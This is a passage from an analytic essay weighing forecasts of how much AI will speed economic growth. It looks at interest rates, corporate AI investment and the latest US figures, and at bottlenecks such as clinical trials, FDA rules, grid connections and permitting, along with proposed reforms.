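But this formula leaves out risk. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model an economy in which AI might bring several huge jumps in productivity or none after the first. Long-run growth averages about 7 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because investors still want safe bonds in case the boom does not come. The extra return they demand for holding shares also rises, by about three percentage points. So although a normal interest rate is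 evidence against a boom that investors are sure of, it is only weak evidence against one they think merely possible.

Ordinary interest rates are even harder to interpret, because inflation pushes them up whether or not anyone expects AI to speed up growth. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) described the economy in late November, mentioning both higher borrowing costs and a 3.8 per cent rise in consumer prices over the year to October.

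Share prices are ambiguous too. Explosive growth should raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and much of the gain could go to customers or to companies not yet listed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was at about 5,860 when Cowen spoke to Patel. It stood at 7,694 in early November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That 31 per cent gain in two years is strong but well within the range of past bull markets.

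Corporate investment looks much less normal. Wachter and Wachter report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle raised their combined capital spending from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. If the companies expect to at least break even, the model implies that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030. Even the low end is more than twice Cowen's pace. But companies can be wrong, and the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended in heavy losses. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5 per cent of American output, compared with 2.4 per cent for the 2026 forecast.

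Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they have done so, and that most of their advice was bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. These are one writer's anecdotes, but they suggest that share prices in 2024 did not fully reflect what AI would do to some companies.

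### The forecasts compared

Forecasts of AI's economic effect measure different things over different periods, so the headline numbers can mislead. The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, for instance, covers only total factor productivity over ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's three scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. Moll and Imas call their 4 to 5 per cent figure a baseline, not a forecast.

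| Source | Measure | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | Ten years | About 0.7% in total |
| Cowen | US growth | 30 to 40 years | 2.5% a year, of which AI adds 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, modest | GDP compared with no AI | 2030 | 1.6% higher |
| Anthropic, substantial | GDP compared with no AI | 2030 | 8.3% higher |
| Anthropic, extreme | GDP compared with no AI | 2030 | 32% higher |
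| Moll and Imas | Growth in advanced economies | 10 to 15 years | 4–5% a year |
| Amodei | Economic growth | Unspecified | 10–15% a year |

Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would make the economy about 5 per cent larger after ten years than it would be with 2 per cent growth. Acemoglu's estimate is lower, implying an output gain of slightly less than 1.6 per cent over the same period. Moll and Imas's baseline gives 21 to 34 per cent, and Amodei's range would more than double output.

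Acemoglu reached his figure of 0.7 per cent by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on those two inputs. If AI took over 20 per cent of tasks and saved an average of 30 per cent, the result would be 6 per cent.

His later remarks focus more on uncertainty and the kind of AI that companies build. In the Kent Clark Center's poll of economists, *AI and Growth*, he wrote of "huge uncertainty" and said that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet. In July 2026 he told Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, that he hoped AI would create new tasks for people as well as automate old ones. He said that Japanese and South Korean carmakers redesigned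 jobs to create many new tasks when they brought in robots, and that American companies did not. As with electric motors, the results depended on what else firms changed when they adopted the machines.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but very little of the growth comes from faster invention. In all three scenarios, faster invention raises output per worker by well under 1 per cent by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research. The economists call this a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. On these estimates, someone could expect growth of 15 per cent and still agree with Cowen that new inventions will arrive slowly.

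Growth is much higher in the model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, where it can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. That growth could be brief. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and with displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, automating 30 per cent of tasks can at most double output, which takes four years at 20 per cent. Growth could continue at that rate only if AI kept automating more tasks.

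Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no destructive AI-driven cyber incidents, and explosive technological progress from automated research. These conditions would probably fail together, so multiplying five separate probabilities would make such growth look less likely than it is. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if growth reached the bottom of Amodei's range.

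### The latest American figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is far above Cowen's 2.5 per cent and within Moll and Imas's baseline, but the four-quarter average is only about 2.2 per cent, because growth was 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over 2 per cent in each of the next two. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports an early estimate of 2.9 per cent for the final quarter of 2026.

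Revisions to US growth estimates are larger than the effect Cowen predicts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent, 0.9 points below its later figure. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 per cent, and the agency raised it to 2.2 per cent a month later.

Output per hour also looks strong. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and by 2.1 per cent over the year, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The yearly figure is exactly half a point above the average since 2007, which seems to fit Cowen's forecast, but it is below the average from 1947 to 2007, before firms had AI. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might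 say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so part of the improvement probably began before most firms used AI.

Growth figures count the building of AI as well as its use. A new data centre adds to output while workers are building it, even if nobody ever does anything useful with it. Wachter and Wachter report that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth over the year to the end of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. That is nearly the half point Cowen forecasts, but it comes from construction and equipment, while his forecast is about what people do with AI.

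Subtracting this spending does not show how the economy would have done without AI. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, says American output would have been markedly weaker without it, but Yglesias points out that the workers and money now going into data centres would not otherwise sit idle. Some would have gone into building houses or factories instead.

Almost all of the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios comes after 2027, so even an economy heading for 15 per cent growth could still look fairly ordinary today.

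## How experiments, regulators and institutions slow invention

### Where a computer can check the answer

AI has advanced fastest in fields where people can check its work without a laboratory. Programmers, for example, can run the code it writes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it a day after its release. In the interview that Sana published, Cowen said that the revolution in coding had already arrived and that sciences without experiments are "pretty uncapped". He doubts that simulation can replace experiments in most other sciences within 20 or 30 years. He thinks even a brilliant AI might fail to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, because physicists may lack data rather than intelligence.

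Davies thinks AI could soon solve practically every problem that mathematicians now find interesting. Progress in mathematics would then slow to a human pace, because people would have to find new problems worth caring about. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, dismisses a similar argument. Less than a week after news of the proof, a colleague told him that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. But Davies's argument would hold even if AI posed excellent questions, because people might not understand them.

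In most sciences, the slow work starts after someone has a good idea. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Google DeepMind's program GNoME labeled many doors by suggesting about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew, but somebody still has to make and measure each material. Jones expects AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, to help the search for cancer drugs but not to make it ten times faster, because so many of the remaining steps are experiments.

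Cowen expects AI to produce more biological ideas than anyone can test. He also expects millions of people, most of them without doctorates, to find work running the experiments. They could run far more experiments at once, but each would take as long as before.

### One drug from molecule to approval

In 2026 Anthropic presented an AI model intended to help researchers design drugs ten times faster. Design is only the first part of drug development. The whole process takes 10 to 15 years, and would take little more than one if all of it sped up tenfold, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). If discovery takes 4 years, and trials and review take 8, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, and making it instantaneous cuts it only to 8.

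Cowen told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years will now take 10. If AI only made discovery ten times faster, it would save that much time only if discovery had taken about 11 of the 20 years. Cowen's example therefore assumes either a very long period of basic research or somewhat faster trials as well.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces its figures:

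| Phase | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: proof of benefit, wider safety | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 6 per cent of drugs pass all three phases. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts overall success at about 10 per cent and the Phase 3 rate at 57.8 per cent. The phases take two to seven years in total, but Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) reports that the average drug takes about a decade and costs more than $1 billion. Much of the extra time probably falls between phases, when companies raise money, plan the next trial and wait for permission.

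No AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval yet. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics found by using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Instant discovery would not have shortened those seven years, because they come after the compound was identified.

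Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, has a better claim to the label, because generative AI both proposed the protein to block and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The trial will give about 320 patients in China a year of treatment or placebo, with the main results expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. Testing a one-year treatment will therefore take about three years, although the 47 hospitals and clinics involved need to enrol only about seven patients each. Most of the wait comes from organising the trial, and better organisation could shorten the wait without any advance in biology.

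Better drugs could also make some trials smaller. In zasocitinib's two main trials, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on placebo. A few dozen patients would be enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda, which now owns the drug, has results from nearly 3,000. One good reason to treat so many is to find rare side effects, which are hard to detect however well a drug works. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people.

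### How many drugs arrive each year

How long each drug takes does not determine how many arrive each year. A 12-year process could deliver 50 drugs a year or 500, depending on how many trials run at the same time. Cowen was writing about the number of drugs when he said that if AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the constraint would be the rate of approval "until the FDA gets its act together".

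*Uneven Frontiers*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade while approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. But the FDA's own pace may not be the main reason. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug company Formation Bio, recalls that when he offered a promising drug to a large company, he was told, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." On his account, the scarce input is money for trials, and the amount needed depends partly on what the FDA demands and partly on how long a disease takes to show whether treatment works.

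AI could ease this limit by choosing better drug candidates, without any change in the law. If it raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, companies could start the same number of drugs and get about 100 approvals a year instead of 50. But if the better candidates failed less often in the early phases, more of them would need Phase 3 trials, which are the most expensive. Teslo puts the current Phase 3 success rate at 57.8 per cent. At that rate, if companies could afford no more Phase 3 trials than they run today, approvals would rise only to about 87 a year even if every drug in those trials succeeded.

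Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules but has added little to the part of drug development where most of the cost and failure occur. Teslo adds that AI systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals, so they need much more data from people before they can predict trial results well. Those data come from trials, so slow trials also slow the improvement of AI.

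Osteoporosis shows that good predictions may not be enough. Researchers have an unusually reliable rat model of the disease, and 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed. Yet Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older drugs probably discourage investment too, so the cost of trials may not explain all of the neglect.

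Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) describes two ways around the bottleneck. AI could find new uses for thousands of approved drugs whose side effects doctors already know. Companies could also turn to China, which has streamlined its approvals and now produces more new drugs than Europe.

### The FDA's rules in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced plans to require one major study by default instead of two, according to press reports quoted in the blog post *The FDA plans to make one major study, rather than two* (2026). This would probably increase the number of drugs more than it would speed up each one. Generate Biomedicines, for example, is running two Phase 3 trials of an AI-optimised asthma drug at the same time, with 786 people planned for each. Dropping one would roughly halve the cost and free patients for other studies, but the result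 would come sooner only if the remaining trial enrolled its patients faster.

The FDA still wants strong evidence from the trials it does require. Gardner (2026) reports in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that in November the agency turned down a lung cancer treatment that had initially failed to extend survival. Using AI to write a better application could not have overcome that objection.

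In a Petrie-Flom Center article, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi sensibly propose that regulators should require a trial only if they can name the uncertainty it would resolve. A near copy of an existing biological drug may not need a new trial of whether it works, because laboratory tests can show how closely it matches the original. A drug that attacks Alzheimer's disease in a new way needs a full trial, even if an AI predicts with high confidence that it will work.

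### Energy, committees and public resistance

Most of the other limits Cowen cites are outside the laboratory. He told Hellermark that energy alone rules out a world economy of hundreds of trillions of dollars within a decade.

The more pressing problem is connecting new supply to the grid. Crawford reports in *A playbook for the next century of progress* that almost 1.6 terawatts of generating capacity was waiting for a connection in the United States at the end of 2024, more than the whole grid had in operation. The average wait was five years, mostly because of permits.

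Federal environmental reviews alone take almost five years on average and run to several hundred pages, plus more than a thousand pages of appendices. They grew so long because opponents won lawsuits by pointing to missing details. AI could draft a review in an afternoon, but it would also help opponents find missing details.

Cowen's favourite example of a slow institution is a university committee that meets to plan how to use AI in teaching. He told Patel that the committee will produce a report, and "the report will not be bottlenecked". He also says that nobody yet knows how to redesign a curriculum around AI, so the problem is partly ignorance rather than obstruction.

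Cowen expects public resistance to grow as AI improves, because more people will resent it or feel threatened. He told Patel that this would be "a massive fight" and that he had no prediction of how it would go. That is hard to reconcile with a numerical growth forecast, which depends on the outcome.

Resistance matters most where opponents can block or delay a project, as regulators can with a drug and neighbours can with a power line. Mathematicians cannot block a proof. In September 2026 Terence Tao and many other mathematicians signed a statement, which Cowen discussed, saying that AI's effect on their field would depend largely on the people who control it, and two months later AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

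Cowen's example of clean water in sub-Saharan Africa shows that knowledge is not enough, but it applies less to rich countries, which have the money and working utilities that many poor places lack.

### Patel's charge of contradiction

Cowen used diminishing returns to explain why reforming one funding agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Patel's example, could matter more than adding billions of AI workers. By Crawford's figures, the NIH received 9,199 grant applications in 1970 and funded 3,264 of them. In 2024 it received six times as many applications but made only three times as many awards. If AI helped scientists write ten times as many good proposals and the budget stayed the same, the success rate would fall from about 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

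Ordinary diminishing returns would not produce a growth rate as low as Cowen's 2.5 per cent. Suppose AI multiplies the number of capable minds by a thousand, which is about ten doublings. If each doubling made progress just 10 per cent faster, progress would end up 2.6 times as fast, enough to raise growth from 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. To get only 2.5 per cent, each doubling would have to speed up progress by about 2.3 per cent. Cowen's figure therefore requires limits on invention that more intelligence hardly loosens.

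Laws and agencies might be such limits, but then his forecast would be largely about politics. AI would also make reform more valuable, since a country gains more from cheaper trials when it has many good drug candidates.

Hellermark asked whether AI could remove its own bottlenecks. Cowen replied that some sectors might run with only AI in the loop, but that most of the economy would not for 20 or 30 years. This is a prediction about what people will allow, so an argument from diminishing returns cannot establish it.

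### What progress-studies writers would change

Crawford wants to reform law, research funding and culture. He thinks regulators are too cautious because they take the blame when something goes wrong and get no credit for the progress they permit. Omegaven, a nutritional fluid that helped prevent liver disease in infants, took fourteen years to get through the FDA despite dramatic early evidence that it worked. Crawford says hundreds to thousands of babies died preventably in that time.

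For construction, he cites a proposal to approve permits by default within about 90 days if the builder certifies that the project follows the law. Inspectors would then check whether it does. Alec Stapp and Brian Potter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would similarly rely on laws that limit pollution rather than laws that require longer studies.

Crawford cites Patrick Collison's suggestion to split the NIH and the National Science Foundation into ten or more independent bodies, so that an idea one agency overlooks can still get funding from another. The NIH repeatedly refused grants to Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel prize for her work on mRNA. Crawford also favours funding whole laboratories for long periods, as Britain does with the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where thirteen scientists have won nine Nobel prizes.

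These funding reforms mostly help good ideas survive, which may matter less if AI makes good ideas plentiful. An exception is the focused research organisation, a non-profit run like a start-up to produce a public good such as an open dataset. AI needs such data, and companies have little reason to give it away.

Teslo's proposals deal more directly with the trials. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is only notified, though it can still inspect or stop them. People in the industry told her that sites there can start giving patients a drug in about half the time it takes in the United States. That saves only months for any one drug, but it would get human data to researchers sooner.

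She also wants more surrogate endpoints, measurements that predict a benefit before patients feel it. Bone density, for example, could be measured instead of fractures. Establishing it as a substitute took 12 years, which she blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than on the science. A 2015 study she cites estimated that bringing cancer treatments to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

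### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei has predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology and medicine into a decade. Crawford notes that this prediction already allows for scarce data, the slowness of the physical world, the complexity of some problems and social constraints. So a tenfold speed-up is what Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center" could achieve despite large bottlenecks. That speed-up might not bring the growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year that Moll and Imas quote from him, because growth figures miss much of the value of new cures.

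The prediction is much more plausible for discoveries than for treatments. If trials and review still took seven years, only the drugs that AI discovered in the first three years of the decade would reach patients by its end. Amodei has speculated that trials will take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it. She is right about diseases that develop slowly, though a trial can stop early if the drug is very effective.

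Cowen's forecast is not so far from Amodei's. If the cures Cowen expects within about 40 years would otherwise take a century, he is predicting a 2.5-fold speed-up, compared with Amodei's tenfold.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a way to make such disagreements more precise. Researchers would choose one technology and define it exactly, state their assumptions about the AI, including the number of AI workers and the machines they control, and then estimate how long development would take. The article responds to claims such as one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that superhuman AI could develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. It identifies only one public attempt at the full exercise, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could double within weeks.

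Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in reply to the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. In 1903 he showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket did not reach space until 41 years later, so the example also supports Cowen's case, because it shows that a calculation can show a technology is possible long before anyone can build it.

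Even if discovering a drug took no time, the time needed to show that it works would vary widely by disease. A psoriasis drug can show its benefit in 16 weeks. A drug that prevents fractures needs three to five years, and one that slows ageing could need decades unless researchers find a reliable early sign that it works.
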